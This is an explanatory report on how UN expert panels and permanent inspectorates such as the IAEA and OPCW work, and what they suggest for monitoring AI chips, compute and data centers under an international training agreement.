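# Expert panels and permanent inspectorates as models for monitoring AI chips and data centers

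## The two kinds of monitoring body

International agreements that limit weapons or trade usually include a way to check whether states comply. Two kinds of monitoring body have a long record. The United Nations Security Council appoints panels of experts, which are small, fixed-term groups that investigate breaches of a UN sanctions regime and report what they find. The members of some arms-control treaties instead maintain a permanent inspectorate with its own staff and budget and a treaty right to inspect sites in member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical weapons and the industry that could make them.

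A government that signed an agreement to limit AI training would want to know who would check the other parties, and whether those monitors could enter the data centers where training happens. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and computing providers confirm the notice before they grant access. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the political challenges, which include choosing the body that would receive the notices and deciding what it could do if it doubted one.

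### Chips, data centers and compute

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running a large model. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centers, large buildings that supply the electricity and cooling the chips need. Engineers call the processing work compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A limit on training could therefore require developers to give notice or get permission before any run above a certain number of FLOP.

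Most proposals for checking AI start from compute because models, data, and algorithms are harder to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party, and anyone can copy data and algorithms. Compute is physical, so a state can withhold it, and large clusters of chips are easier to find and measure than software. Frontier developers also need it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Few firms control the supply, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also lists weak points, including chip smuggling, hardware tampering, and developers renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Still, a data center is a physical site, like a reactor or a chemical plant, so the history of inspecting such sites is relevant.

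### The Security Council, its committees and its panels

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 41, the legal basis for UN sanctions, allows the Council to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade and communications. These powers are unusual because the Council can bind a state that objects, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it.

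The voting rule limits the use of that power. A decision needs nine votes, and on anything other than procedure those nine must include the permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against it is a veto.

The UN Security Council normally sets up a committee to administer each sanctions regime. Its *Subsidiary Organs of the United Nations Security Council* (2023), a set of fact sheets, counts 31 regimes since 1968, 14 of them active in April 2023. All 15 Council members sit on every committee, usually with an elected member in the chair. The committees decide by consensus instead of voting as the Council does, so all 15 members have a veto, as Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) points out. Members often consent by silence, meaning that a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set time. The Somalia committee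 allows five days, and the committee on ISIL and Al-Qaida allows 10 for proposals to add a name to its sanctions list or remove one.

People on the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee's list can appeal to an independent Ombudsperson. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off unless all fifteen committee members object. So even within the Security Council, states have sometimes agreed to a procedure that no single one of them can block.

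Panels of experts work under the committees. The Council began to add these outside investigators in the 1990s, after committees had struggled to monitor sanctions from New York. By June 2024 nine such groups supported ten of the fourteen committees, according to *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024). The Council fixes the size, task and duration of each group. The experts are consultants, usually on one-year contracts, and the UN Secretariat recruits and supports them. They cannot compel evidence, so they depend on public sources and on what states choose to supply. In 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that states had not answered about 40% of its requests.

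That panel is the standard example. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874* (2009) asked the Secretary-General to create a group of up to seven experts for an initial year, "acting under the direction of the Committee". Their job was to gather and analyze information, particularly on breaches, and to recommend improvements. The resolution urged states to cooperate but did not require them to admit the experts anywhere. The Security Council's web page on the panel says that states "are encouraged" to invite it to visit.

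The Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes* explains that once a panel has delivered its report, the committee is responsible for acting on it. A panel can therefore firmly establish a breach and no action will follow if one of the committee's fifteen governments objects. The Security Council also treats creating or renewing a panel as a matter of substance, which makes both decisions open to the veto. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024. Thirteen members voted to extend it for another year and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The United States said the panel had begun to report on Russia's own breaches, while Russia said the panel printed biased information and had become a weapon of the West. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, but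 the sanctions and the committee remained in place.

### Bodies that rest on a treaty

A treaty body is created by a treaty that states sign and ratify. Seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute on 26 October 1956, after a conference of 82 states (Bechhoefer and Stein 1957, *Atoms for Peace*). The OPCW was established on 29 April 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force.

The IAEA and the OPCW are organized in much the same way. All members meet in a conference, where each has one vote. A smaller board supervises the work between those meetings. The IAEA's is called the Board of Governors, and the OPCW's is called the Executive Council, which has 41 members. A permanent secretariat employs the inspectors and keeps the files. The OPCW's secretariat has roughly 500 staff, around 200 of them inspectors. Each member pays an assessed share of the regular budget, so an inspection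 program does not stop merely because nobody has renewed its mandate.

No member of either board has a veto. The IAEA's Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority and the amount of the budget by two-thirds, under Article VI of the Statute, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The OPCW's Executive Council generally works by consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. Its rule for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site in a member state at another member's request, resembles the Ombudsperson's. Any member of the Convention may request one, and stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of the council, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. With 41 members, that means 31 votes.

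In exchange for this independence, a treaty body has rights only over states that have accepted them. The OPCW cannot expel a member under Article VIII of the Convention (text on the reference site Lewik), but a member can leave. IAEA membership binds states even less, because it does not by itself open their nuclear sites to inspectors. The inspectors' rights come mainly from separate safeguards agreements, under which the agency accounts for a state's nuclear material and inspects it.

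### Four properties that come apart

The right to enter sites, permanence, the power to name violators and independence from UN headquarters are, in practice, separate properties of a monitoring body. Discussions of monitoring tend to assume that an inspectorate has all four and a panel has none, but the designers of an AI agreement could combine them in other ways.

A right of entry, meaning a legal right to visit a site without an invitation, does not require a treaty body. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN Security Council created to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, had such a right. The Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) let it inspect the places Iraq declared and any others the Commission itself designated. Iraq accepted the resolution within three days, and the first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.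 But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council made the formal cease-fire depend on Iraq's acceptance. It is hard to picture any state with large AI data centers accepting those terms in peacetime.

Permanence concerns how long a body lasts and whether it needs renewing. A permanent body can still lose access to a country it monitors. North Korea concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in January 1992, but Article 26 kept the agreement in force only while the country remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Leaving the NPT therefore also ended the agency's right to inspect, as an *Introductory Note* (2009) to resolution 1874 sets out. Temporary bodies can also last a long time. The North Korea panel operated for almost fifteen years on mandates of about a year each, though nobody could have counted on that in advance.

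Attribution means finding who committed a breach, which is separate from finding that one occurred. A body can have this power without any right of entry. In its March 2000 report, the panel on Angola named companies and sitting heads of state as having broken sanctions against the rebel group UNITA, as Kapoor recounts. The OPCW's fact-finding teams in Syria, by contrast, were to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The difference could be large for AI, since a monitoring body could prove that a cluster of undeclared chips exists without proving which company or ministry ran it.

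Both kinds of body depend on the Security Council, but panels depend on it more. A panel needs the Council's consent every year to continue existing, while the IAEA and OPCW do not. The IAEA has, however, sometimes worked under the Council's authority. In 1991 the Council asked it to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities, at declared sites and at others that UNSCOM designated, so the agency drew on the Council's authority as well as its own agreement with Iraq. In 2009 the Council ordered North Korea to give the agency access to people, documents and facilities beyond what its old safeguards agreement required. Treaty bodies also rely on the Council for enforcement. They can report a breach, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, so a permanent member that cannot stop an inspection may still be able to block sanctions.

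### The bodies side by side

| Body | Founding date | Legal basis | Mandate length | Entry rights | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts on North Korea | 12 June 2009 | Security Council resolution 1874 | About one year at a time; ended 30 April 2024 | None; visits by invitation | Renewal by Council vote, open to veto; committee acts on reports by consensus |
| UNSCOM (Iraq) | 3 April 1991 (resolution) | Security Council resolution 687 | No end date in the resolution | Declared sites and any others it designated | Creation by Council vote, open to veto; the Commission chose additional sites itself |
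| IAEA | 26 October 1956 (signing of Statute) | Statute, plus safeguards agreements with states | Permanent | Sites, data and people that safeguards cover | Board of Governors: simple majority; two-thirds on the budget; no veto |
| OPCW | 29 April 1997 (Convention in force) | Chemical Weapons Convention | Permanent | Declared sites; any site in a member state by challenge inspection | Executive Council: two-thirds on substance; three-quarters to stop a challenge inspection |

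The table lists entry rights as written, and inspectors may have less access in practice. For instance, the IAEA's Statute, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, gives inspectors "access at all times" to places, data and people under safeguards. But the agency sends inspectors only after consulting the state concerned, and that state controls its own borders.

The decision rules probably matter more for AI than for most earlier subjects of monitoring. North Korea, Iraq and Angola had no veto, so the Council could set up bodies to monitor them when the permanent members agreed. An agreement on AI training would have to cover the United States and China, which hold two of the five vetoes and are home to many of the leading developers. Under the panel model, either government could end the monitoring of its own data centers with one vote. Under a rule like the OPCW's, the inspected state could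 not take part in the decision, and blocking a single challenge inspection would require 31 other governments to vote against it.

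## The case for expert panels that work from outside

The Security Council can create a panel of experts with one resolution, though a single veto can also end one, as Russia's did to the North Korea panel. The Council does not need the consent of the state under investigation or have to wait for governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty. It can also adjust an existing panel, as it did in 2013 when it raised the number of experts on the North Korea panel from seven to eight.

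Panels also cost little. LeBrun and Rigual (2016), in *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*, put the average panel at five people, whereas the OPCW employs around 200 inspectors. The UN pays for most panels from its regular budget, and its rules call for the lowest fee that will secure an expert's services, as Kapoor notes. Part of the saving comes from hiring the experts as consultants, who do not get the paid leave or medical insurance that UN staff receive.

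A panel can follow a breach through any country it touches. *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014), which contains that year's report by the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, describes an example. In 2012 an East African government told the North Korea sanctions committee that it had inspected machine tools bound for Eritrea and suspected they had come from North Korea. The tools were not on any list of banned goods, and nothing else about the shipment pointed to an arms deal. Then a separate UN group, which monitored sanctions on Somalia and Eritrea, found that the recipient on the paperwork was another name for an Eritrean agency that maintained weapons. The North Korea panel reopened the case and wrote to the shipper and the carrier. Smuggled AI chips would pose a similar problem, since a chip that is legal for one buyer may be banned for another, and the paperwork may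 not name the real buyer.

Panels also publish names, and companies and governments sometimes act on them. In *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, Joel Wit interviewed Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance and economics expert from 2015 to 2019. She described a long exchange with SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between banks. Several North Korean banks were still on its network despite UN sanctions. The panel gave SWIFT time to remove them, as it did with anyone it was about to name. SWIFT did not, so the panel put the case in its 2017 report. After heavy press coverage, SWIFT cut the banks off, and Belgium stopped allowing SWIFT to accept fees from them.

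This is Kleine-Ahlbrandt's account of her own case, and SWIFT was probably easier to embarrass than most because it is a well-known company in a Western country and its business depends on banks' trust. She also uncovered a network of North Korean agents who had made hundreds of thousands of transactions through Chinese banks. UN sanctions require states to expel anyone who works for a North Korean bank, but she told Wit that convincing them to do so was often quite difficult.

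According to Kapoor, the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid to Rwanda in 2012 after a panel accused it of violating an arms embargo. Prosecutors in Belgium and the Netherlands have used panel reports in criminal cases. Panels have also advised industry. In 2019 the North Korea panel recommended that insurers and oil companies write contract clauses to cover ships that switch off their tracking signals, and OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, passed this on in a shipping advisory. In the opinion piece *The Panel of Experts on North Korea is dead*, John Everard, another former member, called the end of the panel a major loss.

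### How a panel does its work

A panel's term starts when the Security Council adopts the resolution that creates it, before the panel has any members. The UN Secretariat looks for candidates through a roster of experts, job advertisements, and suggestions from governments and former panel members. It generally advertises for people with at least ten years of experience, including three in the field. The Secretariat sends a draft list to the sanctions committee, where any of the fifteen members can reject a name without giving a reason. Once the committee clears the list, the Secretary-General sends the names to the president of the Security Council.

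One expert acts as coordinator and signs the panel's letters to states, companies and individuals. In the nine months to February 2014, the North Korea panel sent 64 requests for information and received 32 replies. A reply often leads to another letter. After press reports that North Korea was training Ugandan police, the panel wrote to Uganda in November 2013. Uganda replied in December that it had bought no equipment and had received only training, in subjects such as martial arts and marine rescue. In January the panel asked for more detail, particularly about the training of a special police force. The panel had also written to Tanzania in November about North Korean technicians who were reportedly refurbishing Tanzanian fighter jets. It had not received an answer when it finished its report.

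States also hold back information they are supposed to share. The panel knew of cargo seizures that governments had never reported to the committee, although resolution 1874 required them to. Some governments had imposed their own sanctions on people and companies, which suggested they had relevant evidence, but they had not given any of it to the panel.

Experts fill some of these gaps with public sources, such as company records, shipping databases, news reports and commercial satellite images. For instance, an Ethiopian ammunition maker listed a "Korea Mineral Trading General Corporation" among its major suppliers in an online profile. The panel confirmed that the company was not South Korean, treated it as possibly North Korean, and wrote to the Ethiopian government.

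Panels do travel. Over the same nine months, the North Korea panel made seven visits to gather information about breaches, two of them to inspect cargo, and seven more to discuss how states were applying the sanctions. Other panels work inside the sanctioned country when its government allows it, and UN peacekeepers there sometimes give the panels data on weapons they find. This work can be dangerous. In 2017, according to a UN inquiry, militia members murdered two experts investigating in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All of these visits, though, require the host's permission. The North Korea panel could inspect North Korean cargo in other countries' ports but could not enter North Korea.

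Each panel sets its own standard of evidence. The UN's legal office reportedly advises experts to support every allegation with two independent sources, though Kapoor could not establish whether they always do. The standard is lower than in a criminal court and closer to asking which explanation the evidence favors. The panel on Sudan began to attach a level of confidence to each alleged violation.

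A panel can also use older cases as its second source. In November 2009 the Israeli navy found Iranian arms bound for Syria on a ship called the Francop. Years later the North Korea panel obtained photographs of the cargo and compared them with two other seizures from 2009. The rocket fuses had the same shape and markings as fuses from one seizure, and the markings on the rockets resembled those from the other. The crates also carried labels for bulldozer parts and construction equipment, a standard North Korean trick. The panel never saw the weapons themselves, but it concluded that North Korea had very likely made them.

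People under investigation have most reason to complain about how reports are drafted. Experts do not always offer a right of reply, and LeBrun and Rigual heard that short deadlines can leave no time for one. A panel may also name a company in a report while still investigating it, and never clear the company, even if the panel later drops the case for lack of evidence. A small trading firm might not get the ample warning that SWIFT did.

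The report then goes to the sanctions committee. In 2014 the North Korea panel submitted its report on 7 February, and the committee considered it on 24 February. The coordinator sent it to the Council on 3 March, and the Council's president issued it as a UN document dated 6 March. One of Kapoor's interviewees said neither the committee nor any single government can force a panel to change its text, though panels sometimes make changes under pressure. Council members have also delayed reports that criticized them or their partners.

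### The Chong Chon Gang

The best-documented case in the 2014 report began without the panel. In July 2013 Panamanian authorities stopped the Chong Chon Gang, a North Korean cargo ship, as it tried to enter the Panama Canal. They suspected drug smuggling (Marine Link, 2014) but found weapons under a cargo of sugar. Cuba then acknowledged that it had sent "obsolete" Soviet-era arms to North Korea for repair and return, according to the Lincoln Daily News. 38 North's *Full Disclosure* (2013), written six weeks after the search, questioned this explanation because key parts of the shipment seemed to be for North Korea's own defenses.

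The panel got access to the ship, which it said gave it "an unrivalled insight" into North Korean methods. Its full count was 25 shipping containers and six trailers for surface-to-air missile systems, according to a passage reproduced in freekorea.us' *U.N. Panel of Experts releases new report on N. Korea sanctions enforcement* (2014). The containers held two disassembled MiG-21 fighters, 15 engines for the same aircraft, missile components and ammunition. The crew had buried all of this under 10,000 tons of sugar.

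The papers on board were at least as useful as the weapons. They included secret instructions to the captain to load the containers first and cover them with sugar, and a cargo plan that omitted the containers. Other instructions explained how to prepare a false declaration to the canal authorities if the ship needed one to pass through. The panel inferred from these papers "a clear and conscious intention to circumvent the resolutions".

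The panel then investigated the people behind the shipment, relying more on inference. Shipping databases listed the Chongchongang Shipping Company as the ship's owner and operator, but the panel found that Ocean Maritime Management had actually run the voyage from Pyongyang and from a branch in Vladivostok. The captain's messages to Ocean Maritime Management used code words, so the panel concluded that its managers knew about the hidden cargo. The Vladivostok branch replied that it had managed the ship but knew nothing of the weapons or the secret instructions. Phone numbers in the captain's notes pointed to staff at the North Korean embassy in Havana. Chinpo Shipping, which paid some of the voyage's costs, shared an address with the North Korean embassy in Singapore. The panel thought this suggested a centrally managed network. That is a reasonable reading, though the evidence for the network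 as a whole was weaker than the evidence for the cargo.

Cuba argued that it had kept ownership of the weapons, so there had been no transfer, and that the sanctions banned "maintenance" but not "repair". It invited the panel to Havana to discuss this. The panel rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if keeping ownership were enough, any state could lend or lease weapons to North Korea and the embargo would collapse. It therefore found that the shipment and the repair contract each breached the sanctions, and did not need to settle whether the weapons were going back to Cuba. But Cuba refused to hand over the contracts, citing confidentiality clauses, and the panel had no power to demand them. The panel never identified who had sent the weapons or who was to receive them.

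The results were substantial by the standards of UN sanctions. In July 2014, about a year after Panama stopped the ship, the Security Council put sanctions on Ocean Maritime Management. Singapore opened an investigation into Chinpo. The US Treasury (2014) reproduced the panel's photographs of the ship and its cargo. The North Korean general who negotiated the deal seems to have lost his job, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council called the episode the biggest success to date for these sanctions.

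CFR credited Panama, which seems right. A search for drugs uncovered the weapons, and the panel worked out who had arranged the shipment and how. Its findings probably made the later sanctions easier to justify, although the Council might have acted on Panama's evidence alone. The process was also slow. At recent growth rates, the compute used for frontier training would have quadrupled between the seizure and the sanctions.

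### What panel members told interviewers

The Chong Chon Gang was an unusually favorable case for a panel because the host government wanted to help. LeBrun and Rigual studied how panels work under more ordinary conditions for the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva. They interviewed 17 current and former panel members, 12 of them arms experts, along with seven outside specialists and four UN staff. The interviews, most of them held between July and December 2015, followed a questionnaire of more than 30 questions and lasted an hour on average. All participants were anonymous.

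The study's sample is small and was recruited partly through professional networks. The study concentrates on six African countries and includes only sanctions regimes without a nuclear component, so it leaves out the North Korea panel. Members of the panels it covers could often enter the sanctioned country, which makes their complaints about access more telling.

When the researchers asked which of five problems was most pressing, the experts put recruiting qualified colleagues first and obstacles to their investigations a close second. They also rated eight aspects of their work from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Freedom of movement and member states' responses to findings had the lowest averages, but no average fell below 2, so the experts did not regard any of these problems as crippling. They rated control over their own findings highest, even though some said governments had asked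 for changes to reports.

Sanctioned governments ranged from generally cooperative to fully obstructive. Some repeatedly refused experts permission to travel or restricted where they could go, usually without facing consequences. Obstruction could also come from the UN side. In one case, a sanctions committee wanted the experts to look only at non-state groups. When the experts found leads implicating a government and said they would pursue them, they could not get authorization to travel.

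Almost all the experts thought their one-year term was too short. Hiring begins only after the Council has authorized the panel, but the end date does not move, so some had only seven or eight months to investigate. They also had to write a mid-term report and monthly updates in that time. Four of them asked for a longer mandate, even if only by three months.

The interviews also support some of the case for panels. Experts said that companies had changed their behavior after a report named them, that transport firms had lost their licenses, and that private work with the police had led to arrests. Several thought that the best a panel can do is make violations more costly and more likely to come to light. Another said that "it's crucial to be visible on the ground" and meet soldiers and militias face to face, whatever ends up in the report. These are panel members' accounts of their own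 usefulness, and LeBrun and Rigual did not try to measure whether embargoes worked. The experts warned against judging a panel by whether fewer weapons arrived.

### Trade routes and closed sites

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea was open about how little it could establish from outside the country. In its 2014 report, it used commercial satellite images to follow construction at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The images showed an extension that would almost double the size of the building that reportedly housed a uranium enrichment workshop, but not what was inside. Steam rising from a building next to a reactor suggested that parts of the reactor system might be running. The panel also saw digging and demolition at the nuclear test site, and it acknowledged that images alone could not show their purpose. It could neither confirm nor refute press reports that North Korea had helped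 Syria with chemical weapons.

The panel did better where a weapons program depended on imports. It found that North Korea could not make enough precision machine tools and was buying ordinary commercial parts for its missiles. Nuclear experts told the panel that the country might also need foreign equipment to make fuel rods for a new reactor, so the panel listed the relevant machines and asked states to watch for their export. Trade evidence can therefore show what the operators of a closed site still lack. A panel on AI could similarly trace chips through brokers, shipping records and payments, and estimate how many had reached a country. It would have much more trouble finding out what those chips were computing inside a data center.

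Trade evidence also has gaps. The panel could not tell whether North Korea's prohibited trade had grown or shrunk over the nine months it covered. States did not report every seizure, and smugglers were using more layers of concealment, so a fall in seizures could have meant either less smuggling or better hiding.

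## The case for a permanent inspectorate: nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors would normally visit a site like Yongbyon, which the North Korea panel could study only from satellite images. But North Korea expelled them in 2009, so the agency also monitors that country mainly by satellite, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The agency has access to sites in most other countries. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA.

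The IAEA draws up a plan of visits for each state every year, so a visit does not imply that the state is under suspicion. Its analysts start from the technical routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and do not judge whether the state intends to take any of them, as its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains. A panel of experts usually writes to a government or company because something already looks wrong, so answering can feel like an admission. Washington and Beijing would probably find it easier to open a data center to inspectors who visit everyone's data centers than to people who came because a rival had complained.

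Inspectors who return regularly also learn what is normal. The IAEA compares its own measurements with the operator's over many inspections and uses that history to estimate how much the two should differ at a given plant. Inspectors can then judge a later discrepancy against years of figures, which a one-time visitor would not have.

The IAEA offers "credible assurances" and accepts that absolute ones are impossible. It expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but calls that effect "essentially non-quantifiable". The case for safeguards therefore rests mainly on what the methods can detect and how quickly.

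### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA cannot investigate every missing gram, so it works from a threshold called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

Inspectors must detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material from its declared peaceful use, early enough for other governments to put pressure on the state before it builds a weapon. The IAEA therefore estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has the necessary workshops, has tested its methods, and has finished every non-nuclear part of the bomb.

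| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency turns these estimates into timeliness goals, which set how soon its checks should catch a diversion. Under an IAEA rule cited in a Nonproliferation Policy Education Center study, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear activity exists.

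In practice, the IAEA's detection goals only loosely match the time a state would need to make weapon parts. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave its timeliness goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as one month. A state that started with uranium metal could make the parts in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors could meet their goal and still be late. The gap is narrower than these figures suggest, because the 7 to 10 days exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. A state also could not be sure that inspectors would wait the full month. But the goal still gives other governments much less warning than the phrase "timely detection" suggests.

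An AI agreement would need its own versions of these two numbers. Its drafters would have to decide how much undeclared compute matters and how long a developer would need to do something dangerous with it.

### From declaration to inspection

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, declared or not. The government reports its material and describes each facility that will hold it, including the layout and how material will move through the plant. For a new facility, it must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, so that the IAEA can choose where to take measurements and put cameras before construction makes changes expensive.

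Inspectors next check that the building matches the drawings, a step called design information verification. They do this when the plant is new and repeat it periodically. They also keep a list of the equipment that the plant needs to run. The agency keeps the right to visit even after the operator shuts the plant down, until it has confirmed that the material is gone and that the essential equipment has been removed or no longer works.

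The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank would. It divides the plant into zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and it periodically counts its stock. The difference between the books and the count is material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + increases) − (decreases + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If the count finds 109 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. At a site that holds its material as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero and any difference needs an explanation. At a plant that works with powders and liquids, the books never match the count exactly, since every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and filters. AI chips would be easier to account for than powders and liquids because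 they can be counted as separate items.

This error is the main weakness of nuclear accounting. The IAEA expects a standard uncertainty of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance. For a plant that has handled 800 kg since its last count, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. To avoid false alarms, the agency typically treats a difference as meaningful only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations. With a threshold of two, a diversion of 8 kg from this plant would trigger an alarm only about one time in six. Adding up the differences over several periods and requiring near-real-time reporting from plants that handle large amounts both help. But if accounting were the only check, measurement error could still hide slow diversion from a large plant.

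Between visits, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and other instruments. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but does not lock it. The simplest kind joins the lid to the body with a wire and has unique markings so that nobody can swap in a copy. Electronic seals run a fiber-optic loop around the closure and log each opening. Cameras record the area, and other instruments take measurements automatically. At some research reactors, for example, a device tracks the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor has produced. The result can reveal whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared plutonium.

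Together, these devices maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and whether anyone has touched it. If the record is intact, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, they remeasure the material to find out whether any is missing. For material that is especially hard to remeasure, they normally use two independent devices, so that one failure does not break the record.

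Routine inspections combine these methods. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, take their own measurements and check the seals. Under the standard agreement, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week for others. It can make some routine visits without notice. Inspectors sometimes visit fuel factories at short notice on random dates, while the operator files its production data almost in real time, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows when anyone will check them.

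Surprise inspections also help against borrowing, where one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The agency can inspect both plants at once or make the dates too unpredictable to plan around.

Routine inspectors may visit only agreed points within a plant, and the IAEA must keep the number and length of visits to the minimum it needs. A state can also decline any inspector the agency proposes to send there, even though the IAEA's Board of Governors has already approved that person.

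Some of the limits exist to protect secrets. A government can ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, which lets inspectors track what goes in and out without studying the process. Plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges present a harder problem because the centrifuge design is sensitive. For plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the agency has a special arrangement that protects technical details while letting inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times. AI companies would probably demand something similar for their training methods and model weights, and the nuclear precedent suggests that the need for secrecy alone does not have to rule out inspections.

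Environmental sampling can detect traces that accounts and cameras miss. Inspectors wipe a surface with an ultraclean cotton cloth, and laboratories analyze particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show what people are handling in a room or handled there in the past. Inspectors can swipe their own hands and clothing before going in, so that the laboratory can check for contamination they brought with them. The first samples from a site give a baseline, and the agency asks the state to explain any result that does not fit its declared activities. An AI inspectorate could copy much of the nuclear system, but because computation leaves no such particles, it would lack one of that system's best ways of learning what happened before the inspectors arrived.

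The IAEA can seek a special inspection when it considers the state's explanations and the results of routine visits inadequate. Such an inspection may go beyond the usual schedule or the agreed points. It comes closest to a right to search, but the agency must first consult the state, and it gets the additional access "in agreement with the State". A special inspection is also openly a response to doubt, so it loses the main political advantage of routine inspection.

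### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store. They measure a random sample, which has to be large enough to make cheating risky. The IAEA calculates the sample size with this formula, rounding up:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check and N is the number in the store. β is the agency's accepted chance of missing a diversion, and d is the number of items a diverter would have to empty to collect one significant quantity.

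If inspectors check n items out of N at random, they miss any one emptied item with probability 1 − n/N and miss all d of them with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium. Four cans make up the 8 kg significant quantity, so d is 4. If the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing the diversion, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 100 × (1 − 0.562) is 43.8, so inspectors must check 44 cans for a 90% chance of detection. The IAEA also commonly aims for a 50% or 20% chance, which would require checking only 16 or 6 cans.

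IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr point out in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. It treats the chance of missing each emptied can as independent of the others. The approximation makes little difference in this example. The exact chance of missing all four emptied cans is about 9.4% with a sample of 44, and would be just over 10% with 43.

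A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every can holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who empties as few items as possible. If two of the 100 cans held 4 kg each, the operator would need only those two, and inspectors would have to check 69 cans for the same 90% chance of detection. Grouping similar items before sampling reduces this problem.

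A diverter could also take a little from many cans. Removing 1 kg from each of eight would leave more altered cans, so a sample of 26 would have a 90% chance of including one. But the inspectors would then need an instrument that could tell a half-full can from a full one. They usually divide the sample among several methods, using quick checks for empty containers and slower, more precise measurements for small losses.

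Sampling also shows the practical value of a permanent inspectorate. On a first visit, inspectors might have to measure 44 cans. If they sealed those cans, and the seals and camera records were intact a year later, they could remeasure far fewer. A temporary team with the same legal rights but no earlier record would have to measure the full sample each time.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

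All of these methods work best at sites that a state has declared to the IAEA. Before 1991, Iraq hid a weapons program while under ordinary safeguards, and North Korea's secret work exposed similar weaknesses soon afterwards. The agency then looked for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997, this led to a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that a state adds to its existing safeguards agreement.

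The protocol widens what a state must report. Under the standard agreement, inspections concentrate on places where nuclear material is present. A factory that makes centrifuges may contain none, even though its products could enrich uranium for a bomb. The protocol covers such factories, along with uranium mines, relevant research and certain imports (Arms Control Association, 2026). The association, an advocacy group, counts 144 states with a protocol in force, plus Euratom, the European nuclear organization.

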